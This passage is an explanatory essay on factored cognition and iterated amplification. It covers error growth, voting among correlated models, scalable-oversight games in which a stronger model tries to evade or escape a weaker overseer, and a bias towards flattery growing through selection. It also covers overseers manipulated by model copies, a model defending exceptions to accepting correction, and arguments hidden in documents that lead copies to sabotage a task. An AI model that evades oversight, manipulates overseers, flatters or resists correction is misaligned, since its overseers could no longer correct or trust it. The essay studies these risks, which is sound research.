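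One would expect that weakness from the method. If a character pockets a key in chapter 2 and the key solves the mystery in chapter 30, the model has to include or omit it long before the story shows that it matters. Once a low-level summary leaves it out, no later step can recover it. Because the book was divided in a fixed way, the model also couldn't go back to the text to look for the key. In the amplification scheme, H could ask about it, but only after realising there was something to ask about.

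These results are now mainly of historical interest, since later models can read a whole novel at once. The book experiment still shows that training on small pieces of feedback can produce usable work on a task that takes a lot of work to judge as a whole. It is weaker evidence for the strong form, because most summaries were much worse than what a person who had read the book could write.

### Models that call other models on parts of the input

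Splitting is still useful even with longer context windows (the amount of text a model can read at once), because models often do worse as the input grows, even when it fits. In *Recursive Language Models* (2025), Alex Zhang, Tim Kraska and Omar Khattab store the long input as data in a programming environment instead of giving it to the model directly. The model writes short programs to search the input, cut it into pieces, and send pieces to further model calls. It then combines the replies, using code if that helps.

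They compared this system with GPT-5 alone reading the input, and with a version that could write programs but couldn't call a model on pieces of the input. Scores are percentages, and higher is better.

| Task | GPT-5 alone | Programs only | Programs and calls on pieces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classify many entries and count them | 44.0 | 36.0 | 56.5 |
| Find all pairs of users whose entries meet a condition | under 0.1 | 43.9 | 58.0 |
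| Answer a question from 1,000 documents | 0 | 88.0 | 91.3 |
| Answer questions about a large body of code | 24.0 | 58.0 | 62.0 |

GPT-5 scored 0 on the third task because the documents exceeded its input limit, as did some inputs in the fourth task. The first two tasks are a fairer comparison because their inputs fit within the limit.

Calling the model on separate pieces of the input helped most with classifying and counting, where each entry needs some judgement but is independent of the others. On the document and code tasks, most of the improvement came from searching the input with a program. When the researchers replaced GPT-5 with Qwen3-Coder, an open model, the version without these extra calls did better on both the document and code tasks. Splitting up the reasoning seems to help when the pieces are independent and may hurt performance when they aren't.

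A 2026 revision of the paper added a small model, based on Qwen3-8B, that the researchers had trained to work this way. It scored 28.3% higher on average than the original Qwen3-8B. This suggests that models can learn to get better at dividing tasks, which Ought's participants struggled to do.

In the main experiments, the further calls went only one level down, although the name suggests deep trees, and for GPT-5 they went to the smaller GPT-5 mini. Together, these results are good evidence for the weak form on tasks with long inputs and known answers. The strong form concerns tasks that are hard to think through, which may have short inputs.

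### The objection from human organisations

John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, thinks ordinary companies already provide evidence against the strong form. In a deliberately one-sided critique of factored cognition, he argued that anyone who has worked in a company with more than a dozen people has seen how badly humans split up intellectual work. If people were good at it, firms would have enormous financial reasons to take advantage of that.

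One of Wentworth's examples is a contract written by a business owner, who knows what it should achieve but not much law, and a lawyer, who knows the law but not the business. He expects someone who knows both to write a better contract than the two of them together, even though people have been working on this problem for centuries. He grants that many tasks split well. But an alignment scheme built on factored cognition has to split every part of a problem, and then every part of those parts, so it fails if there is even one piece that nobody can split.

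Two parts of the tram project show when the objection holds. The passenger forecast is easy to split because the estimates for different zones hardly affect one another. City governments and consultancies already divide forecasts among many people.

Suppose a bridge on the planned route is too weak for the trams. A worker who is only asked "How should we make this bridge carry 60 tonnes?" will price steel reinforcements. But the best solution might be to buy lighter trams and run them more often, which would also allow shorter platforms and a smaller depot. Splitting the work in the obvious way, with one worker on the bridge and another choosing trams, makes the result worse because the bridge worker doesn't know that the trams' weight can change, and the worker choosing trams doesn't know about the bridge.

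An engineer who joined the discussion of Wentworth's critique had often seen this on technical projects. A problem with a laser might be best solved by a different algorithm, and a problem with a chip might disappear once someone understood what the customer really needed. Teams of ten could handle this because the members constantly explained things to each other, until they all understood much of the project. The project would have collapsed if a hundred people had replaced them and each spent a tenth of the time on it.

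### Are copies easier to organise than people?

Christiano and colleagues had drawn the opposite lesson from organisations, which they say often do much better than individuals. They also expected copies of X to be easier to coordinate than people, because every copy is trained solely to solve the problem in front of it, leaving no office politics or conflicting ambitions to manage.

Wei Dai, a longtime participant in alignment discussions, argued against Wentworth that economic theories of why organisations are inefficient nearly always assume that people want different things. Without that assumption, most of the inefficiency in those theories disappears. Dai asked why the problems of real firms should carry over to HCH, where everyone wants the same thing and labour is free.

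Wentworth answered that the start-ups he had worked at, with about 20 people who broadly shared the same goal, still had plenty of coordination problems. Much of the difficulty is finding out what somebody else knows. Another participant described a shared house early in the Covid pandemic, where the residents trusted each other completely but spent hours every week negotiating what each person could do. They solved this by putting a price on each unit of infection risk. The price was meant to inform people rather than to stop cheating, since they couldn't easily work out for themselves how much their plans would burden the others.

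Shared goals would improve the passenger forecast, because consultants who hope to win the construction contract have a reason to inflate the numbers for their zones, while copies of X whose only goal is to answer correctly would not. Shared goals wouldn't solve the bridge problem, because the bridge worker in the example is already honest and helpful but hasn't heard that lighter trams are possible.

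Shah replied that a firm has to teach its procedures to every employee, while developers need to train only one model, however many copies they run, so they can use a much more elaborate procedure. This does help with the bridge. A rule might require anyone who reports a cost to also report which requirement caused it and what relaxing that requirement would save. The bridge worker would then answer that reinforcement costs 30 million and that none is needed below 40 tonnes. H could pass that on to whoever is choosing the trams.

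Wentworth accepted this argument, but said that if so much depends on better procedures, researchers should be testing them on people now. He was less persuaded by Shah's point that amplification could in effect build far larger organisations than any that exist. If each model can ask two subquestions, 100 rounds correspond to a tree of about 2¹⁰⁰ workers. Wentworth replied that bureaucracies usually get worse as they grow, and saw no reason to expect the opposite at enormous sizes. They also disagreed about what Ought's relay shows. Shah had predicted beforehand that ten minutes would be far too short for one of the harder puzzles, and would have been more optimistic about half-hour turns.

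William Saunders, who led Ought's machine-learning projects, described a version of HCH in which workers follow a detailed manual instead of relying on ordinary common sense, as a crowd hired online might. The designers write and test the manual in advance, and it includes instructions for splitting each kind of question. Workers need these instructions because someone who sees only a sentence or two has very little context for applying common sense. If HCH works this way, hired strangers with no such manual, like most of the relay players, are a poor guide to what it could do.

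The manual for the forecast can be a page long. The manual for the bridge needs something like the rule about reporting requirements, and someone has to think of that rule before the problem comes up. An experienced firm could probably do this for bridges, since heavy vehicles on weak bridges are a familiar problem, but it would be much harder for an interaction that nobody has met before. Safety also comes to depend on the manual, because workers who mechanically follow instructions on tiny fragments may not notice an obviously harmful request that people may trust a crowd of decent workers to refuse.

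### Knowledge that nobody can write down

Some knowledge may be impossible to put into written instructions. The mathematician Srinivasa Ramanujan wrote down many correct formulas but could not fully explain how he had found them. An experienced engineer may sense that something is wrong with a design hours before working out what it is. If a task depends on such *tacit knowledge*, dividing it among workers who communicate only in writing could lose the knowledge needed to solve it.

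One reply is that individual thinking is already factored. No one can hold a whole proof or transit system in mind at once, so even a person who spends years on a problem works on one small question after another. But that person carries context from each question to the next. Someone who turns to the bridge after a month on the tram project still has a sense of how the trams, platforms and depot fit together, most of which they never wrote down. A new worker gets only the question and whatever notes come with it, which is why the relay player spent ten minutes reading ten pages.

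Tacit knowledge matters little for the forecast. A veteran planner might feel, perhaps rightly, that the total is too high, but a worker can check this by comparing the forecast with passenger numbers on similar lines. Tacit knowledge could matter a great deal for the bridge, because the hard part is thinking of lighter trams.

The idea of using lighter trams could also come from X, which can read all the material and treat the problem as a whole, as in the 2018 experiments. A copy of X might suggest them because it has learned from thousands of engineering projects, even if it can't explain where the suggestion came from. H could then split the checking among copies of X that don't need the original insight. One would compare the trams' weight with the bridge's limit, another would work out whether more frequent trams could carry the same number of passengers, and a third would compare the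 costs.

This is why Ought moved from splitting tasks to splitting evaluation, and it seems the best answer to the tacit-knowledge objection. That answer works only when an idea's value can be judged from separate facts that somebody can check. If the engineer objects that the whole design is fragile, with no single part to blame, the judges face the same problem as those who had to decide from a few short quotations whether Ebert liked a film.

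## How do errors grow when answers are combined?

Even when a task splits cleanly, some of the answers to its parts will be wrong. If the final answer needs every part to be right, a low error rate on the parts can lead to a high error rate on the whole task. The size of this increase depends on how many mistakes H catches while combining the answers, and on whether different copies of X tend to make the same mistakes.

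### A bound on the error

To apply a shuffle many times, H needs two correct answers from X about a power half as high. Powers 2 and 3 are level 1, powers 4 to 7 are level 2, and so on. Let eₙ be the share of questions at level n that X gets wrong. X never copies its training answers perfectly, so each distillation can add to this share, by at most d.

At level 1, H uses only lookups and makes no mistakes, so X is wrong at most d of the time. At every later level, the amplified system fails only if at least one of its two subanswers is wrong, which happens at most 2eₙ₋₁ of the time. X then adds up to d of its own:

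e₁ ≤ d and eₙ ≤ 2eₙ₋₁ + d, so eₙ ≤ (2ⁿ − 1)d.

| Level | Powers | Largest possible error | With d = 0.5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2–3 | d | 0.5% |
| 2 | 4–7 | 3d | 1.5% |
| 3 | 8–15 | 7d | 3.5% |
| 4 | 16–31 | 15d | 7.5% |
| 5 | 32–63 | 31d | 15.5% |

This bound holds however the mistakes are related. If they are all independent, the error at level 5 is 1 − 0.995³¹, or 14.4%, which is only slightly below the bound.

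The tram forecast is harder because adding up 1,024 zones in pairs takes ten levels. The bound is then 1,023d, which guarantees nothing when d is 0.5% because it exceeds 100%. If mistakes were independent, the total at that d would be exactly right less than 1% of the time. To guarantee a correct total 99% of the time, each distillation could add only about one mistake per 100,000 questions.

The 2018 experiments by Christiano and colleagues showed both kinds of loss. The amplified system was slightly less accurate at each level than X was at the level below, because it needed several correct answers from X at once. X was always less accurate than the amplified system it learned from, though one might have hoped it would overtake that system by smoothing out random mistakes in its training data.

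An error rate can double while rising only "slightly", because an increase from 0.5% to 1% is barely visible on a graph and five levels are too few for the growth to become dramatic. The bound also treats d as fixed, but further training can reduce it. X's accuracy dropped whenever the program moved on to larger shuffles, then recovered with more training.

### Why real tasks may do better or worse

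The bound counts any mistake as a failure, but a passenger forecast can be slightly wrong and still be useful. Suppose all zones are the same size and each figure is off by about 10% in a random direction. The errors mostly cancel, and the total is off by about 10%/√1,024, or 0.3%. If X instead overestimates every zone by 10%, the total is 10% too high, however many zones there are.

Checks can also stop errors from growing. In the 2018 experiments, H could answer "?" when X's subanswers were inconsistent or inconclusive, for example when X's suggested first step on a path wasn't next to the starting point. When H caught a wrong subanswer this way, it returned "?" instead of a wrong answer that X would learn.

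Suppose H catches a share c of the wrong subanswers and manages to replace them with correct ones. The bound becomes

eₙ ≤ 2(1 − c)eₙ₋₁ + d.

If c is 75%, each level passes on only half the error rate of the level below. With d at 0.5%, the error rate then never exceeds 1%, however many levels there are. In general, errors stop multiplying once H catches and repairs more than half of them. H can do this easily for the first step of a path, which can be checked against a map, but it is much harder for a claim such as "residents will accept three years of construction", which can't.

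H can also check for errors by asking redundant questions. For example, H could estimate tram passengers both by adding up zones and by scaling up the figures from a similar city, then investigate if the two estimates disagree. This requires more calls, but it works even when H can't tell which subanswer is wrong.

But many real questions need more than two subanswers. If a verdict on a transit plan needs ten correct subanswers, and each of those needs ten more, the error bound grows from d to 11d to 111d. If d is 0.5%, the bound is 55.5% at the third level.

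*Right-Sizing LLM-Agent Decomposition in VAT Determination* (2026) discusses how errors combine when language models work out which sales tax applies to a transaction. It starts by multiplying the accuracies of all the steps, which gives the chance of a fully correct result if mistakes are independent. Real accuracy can be higher if mistakes cluster on the same hard cases, or lower if passing work between models introduces new mistakes.

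Errors that cluster do less harm here because one wrong step is enough to ruin the answer. If two subanswers are each wrong 10% of the time, both are right in 90% of cases when the mistakes always coincide, 81% when they are independent, and 80% when they never coincide. But the most obvious remedy, asking the same question several times and taking a vote, is much less effective when errors cluster.

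### Reliability amplification by voting

*Reliability amplification* is Christiano's name for combining several runs of an unreliable system into a system that fails less often. He thought amplification by imitation would need it, because reliability would otherwise fall with every round.

Suppose three copies answer the same question and each is wrong 10% of the time. If their mistakes are independent and wrong answers always agree, the majority is wrong when exactly two copies fail or when all three do:

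3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 0.027 + 0.001 = 2.8%.

If three answers are each wrong independently at a small rate e, their majority vote is wrong at a rate of about 3e², so voting helps most when mistakes are already rare. If H took such a vote on both subanswers at every level of the shuffle task, with d at 0.5%, the error at level 5 would be about 0.5% instead of up to 15.5%. X would have to produce three times as many subanswers.

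If all three copies fail on the same tenth of the questions, the majority vote also fails on that tenth, so the extra calls don't improve accuracy. Voting can even increase errors: if each copy gets a question wrong 60% of the time, a majority of three independent votes is wrong 65% of the time.

A majority vote also needs answers that can match. If three copies each design a good tram route, the routes will probably differ. Christiano therefore proposed that the copies discuss the problem, each suggest an action, and then vote for every suggestion they approve of. The suggestion with the most votes wins, with ties broken at random. This works only if sound copies can recognise good suggestions better than chance. If 99 answers are good, one is bad, and the copies can't agree on which are which, voting can't get the failure rate below 1%.

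Long tasks add another difficulty, because once the group has adopted one copy's first step, the other copies may not understand the plan behind it well enough to continue if that copy later fails. They would need to agree on a shared plan, which takes time away from the task. Christiano thought voting could plausibly make up for the reliability lost in amplification, but he wasn't sure. He thought that if it couldn't, cascading failures might make the whole approach unworkable.

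Training on approval gives some protection against an overseer's random mistakes. If the overseer mistakenly approves of a terrible action in a random 1% of cases, the action's average reward rises by only 0.01, and a learner that picks the action with the highest average will still avoid it. An imitator would learn to reproduce the mistake 1% of the time. But if the overseer always makes the mistake on the same kind of question, the action's average reward on those questions will be too high, and the approval learner will take the action every time.

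### Language models tend to share mistakes

Different models often make the same mistakes, so using them instead of copies of one model makes errors less independent than one might expect. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared 71 models on more than 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. Errors were more alike among models from the same company and among more accurate models, even if the accurate models came from different companies and had different designs.

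Shared errors affect models that judge other models. Kim and colleagues found that a judge overestimated the accuracy of weaker models, because it marked a wrong answer as correct whenever it would have given the same one.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, developed a measure of similarity that allows for the fact that two good models will often agree just by being right:

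similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Chance agreement is the agreement expected from two independent models with the same accuracies. A score of 0 means the models agree no more than chance, and 1 means they always agree. The calculation uses the probability each model gives to every option, so it also distinguishes between different wrong answers.

Goel and colleagues found that similarity increased with capability across 130 models, even among models from different developers. They also had nine models judge other models' written answers without an answer key. All nine gave higher scores to models more like themselves, even after the researchers adjusted for accuracy. One Qwen judge scored a small Qwen model at 71% and a larger Llama model at 67%, although the Llama model scored higher on the multiple-choice versions of the questions, 51% to 41%.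 The researchers acknowledge that these results are correlations, and that testing the cause would require a way to make a model less similar without making it worse.

Later work measured what this does to voting. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families decide whether one sentence follows from another. The number of independent votes that k judges are worth is

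k / (1 + (k − 1)φ),

where φ is the average correlation between two judges' errors. With nine judges and a correlation of 0.391, this comes to about 2.2. Even an unlimited number of such judges would be worth only 1/0.391, or about 2.6.

The panel was right 72.0% of the time. Kohli estimated that independent judges with the same individual error rates would have reached about 94%. The best single judge scored 71.8% and beat the panel on two other sets of questions. Kohli took the majority view of 100 people as the correct answer and deliberately included many questions on which people disagreed, so some of the judges' "mistakes" may be reasonable minority opinions. This is less of a concern when questions have definite answers, as in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), where a vote among 15 models scored 84.3% and the best single model scored 90.5%.

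*When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) points out that no method that chooses one of several models' answers can be right more than 1 − β of the time, where β is the share of questions that every model gets wrong. Chen tested 67 models on 330 mathematics problems, and every model failed on the same 17 (5.2%). Because 17 is a small count, the true rate could be anywhere from 3% to 8%.

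Amplification can avoid this limit on the original question, because H can build an answer that none of the copies would have given. The limit still applies to each subquestion if H can only choose among the replies. If every available model suggests steel reinforcements when asked about the weak bridge, H can ask all of them and still not get a suggestion to use lighter trams.

### A million steps without an error

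Copies of a single model can make nearly independent mistakes when those mistakes are slips on easy questions rather than misconceptions. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) used this in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*. Their system, MAKER, solved the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 2²⁰ − 1 moves, or 1,048,575.

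MAKER used a separate model call for each move. Each call received the rules, a strategy for solving the puzzle, the current position of the disks and the previous move. It returned the next move and the new position, which went to the next call. Nothing else carried over, so no call had to process the long history of earlier moves.

For each move, the system kept collecting answers until one had three more votes than any other. If a single answer is wrong with probability q, and all the wrong answers are the same, then the wrong answer wins with a lead of k with probability

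qᵏ / (qᵏ + (1 − q)ᵏ).

Ordinary answers had an error rate of roughly one in 1,000, so a million moves without voting would contain about 1,000 errors. Requiring a lead of two votes reduces the error rate to about one in a million, which gives roughly a 35% chance of finishing without a mistake. A lead of three reduces it to one in a billion and raises the chance to about 99.9%. Each extra vote in the lead divides the error rate by about 1,000, so the required lead grows very slowly with the length of the task.

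Meyerson and colleagues used GPT-4.1 mini, a small and cheap model, and the system completed every move correctly. To test how often the model's mistakes coincided, they had first run it twice on 10,000 sampled moves, and it never got the same move wrong both times.

The model's mistakes over the full million moves were not perfectly independent. A few moves were much harder for it for no apparent reason, and one needed 18 rounds of voting. MAKER also threw away any answer that was too long or in the wrong format, because the model's reasoning was more likely to have gone wrong in those answers. This hardly changed the average error rate, but it reduced the number of moves on which the first two votes were both wrong.

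The puzzle was unusually suitable for this method. Every position had one correct next move under the given strategy, so the program could count identical answers as votes. A short prompt could hold all the information needed for a move, and the moves were similar enough that the researchers could estimate the error rate from a sample before paying for the full run. Most importantly, the correct answer was nearly always the most likely one, and voting is useful only when the most common answer is right.

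The result shows that a very long chain of steps doesn't have to fail, which counters the most pessimistic reading of the bound. It doesn't show that models can find the steps, because the researchers supplied both the strategy and the division into moves. A short ordinary program can also solve the puzzle, whereas designing a transit system has no known procedure and no single correct next step. Meyerson and colleagues describe their work as testing *execution* and not *insight*, and leave open whether some important problems can't be broken into such small steps. In a preliminary experiment, they had models propose and vote on ways to split up the multiplication of large numbers, and they call the results promising.

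*On the Reliability of Networks of AI Agents* (2026) develops a theory of when cross-checking keeps errors near zero in a large network of models, and gives MAKER as an example of the same principle. The theory doesn't cover debate between models in general, because arguments can be persuasive and confidently wrong.

### Weaker systems overseeing stronger ones

Errors can also build up across a series of overseers, as in recursive reward modelling, where each agent helps to evaluate the next. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) estimates how likely such a series is to succeed. A trusted model, the Guard, oversees a stronger model, the Houdini, which tries to evade it. If the Guard wins, the Houdini becomes the trusted Guard for the next stage. The series succeeds only if the Guard wins at every stage.

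The researchers measured skill with Elo ratings, which come from chess. The Guard's chance of winning is

1 / (1 + 10^((Houdini's rating − Guard's rating)/400)),

so players with equal ratings each win half the time, and a player rated 400 points lower wins once in 11 games.

Suppose the target model is 800 points more capable than the first Guard, but the game favours Guards by 400 points. With one stage, the Guard is 400 points behind and wins 9% of the time. With two stages, each Guard faces a model 400 points more capable, so each has an even chance and both win 25% of the time. With four stages, each Guard wins 76% of the time, and all four win 33% of the time. With eight, each wins 85% of the time, but the chance that all eight win drops to 27% because there are more opportunities to fail.

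Dividing the gap into stages helps here only because the game favours the Guard. If it didn't, a single stage would be best, with about a 1% chance of success. Engels and colleagues prove this for the case where both players' ratings rise at the same rate as general capability.

They estimated real ratings from four games between language models and measured general capability with scores from Chatbot Arena, a public website where people compare chatbots. The results below are for a target 400 points above the first Guard, with the best number of stages for each game.

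| Game | What the Guard must do | Estimated success |
|---|---|---|
| Mafia | As one of five villagers, find the player who is secretly eliminating them | 13.5% |
| Debate | Judge which of two arguing models is right | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | Spot a hidden fault in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping in a simulated company | 9.4% |

A judge in Debate would be right 50% of the time by tossing a coin, while a Guard acting at random in the other games would almost never win, so Debate's large apparent lead is not a like-for-like comparison. More capable models were better judges in Debate but no better at winning debates, which is encouraging. In Backdoor Code, more capable attackers won more often because they were more likely to produce a program that worked as intended, not because they hid their faults better.

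These percentages depend heavily on their assumptions. Engels and colleagues ran only single-stage games and multiplied those results to estimate the results for several stages. This assumes the stages are independent, although a mistake at one stage could easily make the next Guard worse. They also assumed that the straight lines they fitted to the ratings continue beyond the models they tested. The models played deceivers only because a prompt told them to. Above all, the calculation treats beating a model in a game as making it trustworthy, which is much harder.

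The figures are therefore poor estimates of the risk from any real system. The relationship between the number of stages and the overall chance of success is more useful, because it shows what developers would have to measure. An amplified overseer might improve the odds at each stage, but the paper didn't test this.

Follow-up work has so far gone in other directions. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) calls its approach complementary to that of Engels and colleagues, and proposes a way to limit a system's actions during use, with statistical guarantees. Better data from real use also seems to be lacking, since *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports no documented case of a leading AI company using scalable oversight protocols of this kind in production.

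### Drift over rounds

The bound describes errors that grow as questions get larger. Errors can also grow from one round of training to the next on the same question, because each model learns from a system that contains its predecessor.

This isn't a serious danger for the shuffle task, because lookups keep supplying correct facts and corrections spread upwards as X learns. But there are no such facts to look up for a question such as "How much does construction noise matter?" H has an opinion but may rely partly on X's suggestion, which comes from the previous round.

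Suppose each round lowers the model's estimate of the harm from disruption by 2%. After 20 rounds, the estimate is 0.98²⁰, or about 67%, of its original value, although no single step would have looked alarming. If the 2% changes were in random directions, they would typically add up to only about 9%. Drift is therefore most serious when the same bias affects every round, which seems likely in a series of models with shared blind spots.

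H can limit the drift by using judgment that doesn't depend on X. If H removes a share r of the accumulated error in each round, and the round then adds a new bias b, the error settles at about b/r. With a 2% bias, correcting half the error each round keeps it near 4%, while correcting a tenth lets it reach 20%. So H must keep making independent corrections, but doesn't have to be perfect. This becomes harder if H hands more of the coordinating to X, which Christiano and colleagues thought might happen with a sophisticated X.

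How errors grow also depends on whether X's mistakes look plausible to whoever combines the answers. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) compares outside sources with the same error rate and finds that a model is most likely to adopt the wrong answers it already leans towards. So if a model replaces H, as H' did in 2018, and shares X's tendencies, it will be worst at rejecting the mistakes X is most likely to make.

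Another reason for concern comes from Goel and colleagues, who trained larger models on answers from smaller ones that had specialised in the task. The larger models improved by 7.4 percentage points on average and became more accurate than their teachers. But they improved less on tasks where teacher and student had initially been more alike, which suggests that part of the benefit came from knowledge the student lacked. In amplification, the teacher is made largely of copies of the student, so anything new has to come from H, from outside facts, or from combining answers in a way that a single copy couldn't.

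Checking whether the copies agree would be a poor way to detect errors. In Kohli's experiment, even when all nine judges agreed, they were right only 91% of the time, whereas nine independent judges would almost never have been unanimously wrong. If successive models inherit the same bias, they may agree more and more while their answers get worse.

A better test is to set aside questions whose answers come from outside the process and never train on them. For the tram, developers could ask each new model to forecast passenger numbers for existing lines, using only information from before they opened, and compare the forecasts with the actual figures. This would reveal growing optimism about passenger numbers, but not whether the model was giving less weight to noise, because records of past tram lines don't show how much weight noise should get. To detect that, H would have to judge some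 plans without help from X and check whether the amplified system still reached similar verdicts.

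## Can the whole be unsafe when each component seems safe?

Accidental mistakes aren't the only risk in an amplified system. Every copy of X might be honest and competent, and the system might still do something H would never have approved. Christiano's argument that this won't happen is an induction. Write X₀ for the first model and Xₙ for the model after n rounds:

1. X₀ is safe, because it is weak and imitates a trustworthy H.
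2. If Xₙ is safe, then so is Amplify^H(Xₙ), which consists only of H and copies of Xₙ.
3. If Amplify^H(Xₙ) is safe, then so is Xₙ₊₁, which learns from it.

If all three claims hold, every model in the series is safe, however capable it becomes. "Safe" here means that a model doesn't choose its answers to bring about something H would object to. It may still make mistakes, such as forecasting tram passengers badly. The argument is appealing because each new model has a slightly stronger overseer built from the model before it, so nobody has to judge a system far more capable than themselves.

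Christiano knew the argument had gaps. In *Prize for probable problems* (2018), he offered $10,000 for the best evidence that his approach was doomed.

### Good workers in a bad organisation

Yudkowsky wrote a long critique of the approach that March. MIRI, the research institute where he works, published it with Christiano's replies. Yudkowsky first criticized the amplification step, using a thought experiment by the philosopher John Searle. In it, an English speaker in a room follows written rules for handling Chinese characters, and so produces sensible Chinese replies without understanding them. Yudkowsky added that this person couldn't use the room to order the meal they wanted. He argued that, in the same way, a worker's good character affects only what the worker understands.

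Christiano described an amplified system to Yudkowsky as people who each live for a single day and pass messages to one another, with nobody seeing the whole picture. Yudkowsky asked how workers who can barely learn algebra in a day could together invent an advanced method for training neural networks. He argued that if they did it by following rules they didn't understand, they couldn't tell whether the result served a good purpose or a bad one.

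Christiano replied that he wasn't assuming good parts always make a good whole. He thought particular kinds of optimisation make systems dangerous. He planned to start with weak agents that do no optimisation of these kinds, combine them in ways that add ability without introducing it, and repeat. He agreed that well-meaning agents can jointly carry out harmful optimisation, and thought the real disagreement was about how far people can split up hard thinking.

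He later gave an example of his own in *universality and security amplification*. H asks one copy "What does the user want?" and then asks another "What is the best action according to those values?" Both questions seem harmless, but if the first copy reports that the city wants short journeys, the second may propose closing half the tram stops. Together the copies have optimised an incomplete description of what people want, even though neither has lied. Christiano concluded that H has to understand which kinds of optimisation cause trouble, because being sensible isn't enough to avoid this.

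### The wanted behaviour and nothing else

Yudkowsky's other main objection is that training can't easily check that an AI's output does only what was wanted. If you ask an AI for a program that solves Rubik's cubes, you can test the program on scrambled cubes and train the AI on the results. It's much harder to test that the program does nothing else. In his example, the program also manipulates the computer's memory to send mobile-phone signals. He calls this the problem of getting "X and only X", where X is the wanted behaviour.

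An exact imitation of a trustworthy person would avoid the problem, because its outputs would have exactly the same properties as the person's. Yudkowsky found the idea exciting but doubted that anyone could make an imitation close enough to exact. An imitation that was just like Christiano but slightly less intelligent would probably still be safe. One that was only good enough to fool a human judge could be harmful in any way the judge can't detect.

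He also argued that imitating something exactly is harder than outperforming it. A person is far more intelligent than a pocket calculator but can't imitate one without pen and paper. A system that could faithfully imitate a day of human thought would therefore have to be very capable, and might already be dangerous.

Comparing the imitation with the real person is a slow way to expose a dishonest model. Suppose a model predicts honestly except that it assigns a one-in-a-million probability to a harmful message. Each comparison with what the person wrote changes the odds against the model by a factor of only 1,000,000/999,999. A million comparisons change the odds by a factor of about 2.7, and it takes about 6.9 million to reach 1,000 to 1. If each comparison requires a day of human thought, the work would take about 19,000 years.

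Christiano guessed that better methods would need only a small, fixed number of comparisons for each bad model, but he did not rely on exact imitation. He hoped to solve the problem in two other ways. The first is *informed oversight*, in which a more capable overseer sees enough of X's reasoning to recognise an action with a harmful purpose, for instance because a model that shares X's parameters explains it. The second is to use techniques that look for situations in which X is especially likely to behave badly. He said he would largely give up hope if either proved impossible.

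Both methods need an overseer more capable than X, and amplification provides one only if the earlier rounds went well. Amplification and safe distillation therefore depend on each other. Each round relies only on earlier ones, so this dependence isn't circular, but a failure in either step would undermine every later round.

Yudkowsky concluded that the approach couldn't produce a powerful aligned system unless somebody already had an aligned superintelligence. Christiano accepted that the difficulties were real, but thought most of them would arise in other approaches too.

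### Safe for which tasks?

Stuart Armstrong, another alignment researcher, questioned whether safety carries over by induction from one system to the next. In *Problems with Amplification/Distillation*, he points out that most systems are safe only for certain tasks and at certain levels of power. A spam filter is safe as long as it can't influence which messages people send. If Xₙ can safely forecast tram passengers, developers can probably make sure that Xₙ₊₁ can too. But they want Xₙ₊₁ for harder work with more options, such as negotiating with contractors, and its record on forecasts is little evidence that it would do this work safely.

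Armstrong also worried about how H would use the copies. If a project is too large for H to understand, H depends on copies to summarise the facts and predict outcomes, and the wording of a summary can determine what H decides. A bias shared by all the copies would be enough to mislead H, even if none of them lied or conspired.

Such a bias can grow through selection. Suppose H asks many copies for a plan and accepts the first one H likes. H likes 20% of honest plans and 60% of flattering ones. If 10% of X's plans are flattering at first, flattering plans make up 25% of those H accepts. A model trained on the accepted plans starts the next round at 25%, and three more rounds raise the share to 50%, 75% and 90%, even though H never asked for flattery and each model copied its training data faithfully.

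Screening the copies for bad behaviour can go wrong in the same way, because it favours copies that look good. Armstrong adds that the problem could start with H. Someone helping to train an early model might distrust the overseers of later models, and use the copies to manipulate those overseers for what seem like good reasons. Distillation would then teach the next model to manipulate.

He thought his particular examples would be easy to patch, but that patching known holes doesn't show there are no others. He was less sure about another criticism, that solving all these problems would leave little for amplification to do.

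### A model that helps people correct it

Christiano's main answer is *corrigibility*. In *Corrigibility* (2017), he uses the word for an AI's broad willingness to help people notice and correct its mistakes, stay informed and keep control. He argues that, unlike most properties, corrigibility tends to repair itself.

Suppose Xₙ slightly underestimates how much the city's residents value quiet streets. A model that pursued its own idea of a good city would act to preserve the mistake in later models, but a corrigible model would act to make later models share H's actual preferences, so it would help H find the mistake. Christiano compares this to walking along the bottom of a ravine instead of along a balance beam, because small errors lead back towards the middle.

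He also expects corrigibility to be easier to learn than human values. A model doesn't need a detailed understanding of people to predict that they don't want it to mislead them or ignore the off switch. If he is right, the induction only has to preserve the willingness to accept correction, not a complete set of values. Each model must still judge the next one in a way that preserves this willingness.

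Armstrong doubted that any property could serve this purpose. He expected most candidates to be lost between rounds, to be too narrow to guarantee a good result, or to require a full account of human values at the start.

Christiano called his argument informal. He also conceded that corrigibility learned from examples could fail on unfamiliar inputs, so it can't be relied on to protect against that kind of failure. Some departures from corrigibility may also fail to correct themselves. A model that accepts correction except when it is confident that H is about to hurt someone has a reason to defend that exception, even though the exception looked small at first.

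### Messages that mislead every copy

A corrigible worker may still read something that makes it stop cooperating. Christiano calls such a message an *attack*. Voting among copies gives no protection, because an argument that persuades one copy to sabotage the work will also persuade the other copies that read it.

Suppose a contractor hides such an argument in a bid for the tram project. The copy that reads the bid may repeat the argument in its answer, which then misleads the copy above it, and so on up to H. X may also learn the resulting behaviour, because it trains on the answers. A large tree has many places where this can start. If one document in a million contains an attack by chance, a tree that reads a million documents has a 63% chance of meeting at least one attack, and a contractor who plants one deliberately makes the risk higher.

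*Security amplification* means combining workers into a group that is harder to attack than any one of them. Christiano proposes breaking messages into pieces too simple to be attacks. He gives a message complexity k if a careful person making up messages at random would produce it with a chance of 1 in 2ᵏ, so rarer messages are more complex. Every worker is safe if the simplest attack is more complex than any piece a worker has to read. Repeating the process with groups in place of individual workers should make successful attacks more and more complex.

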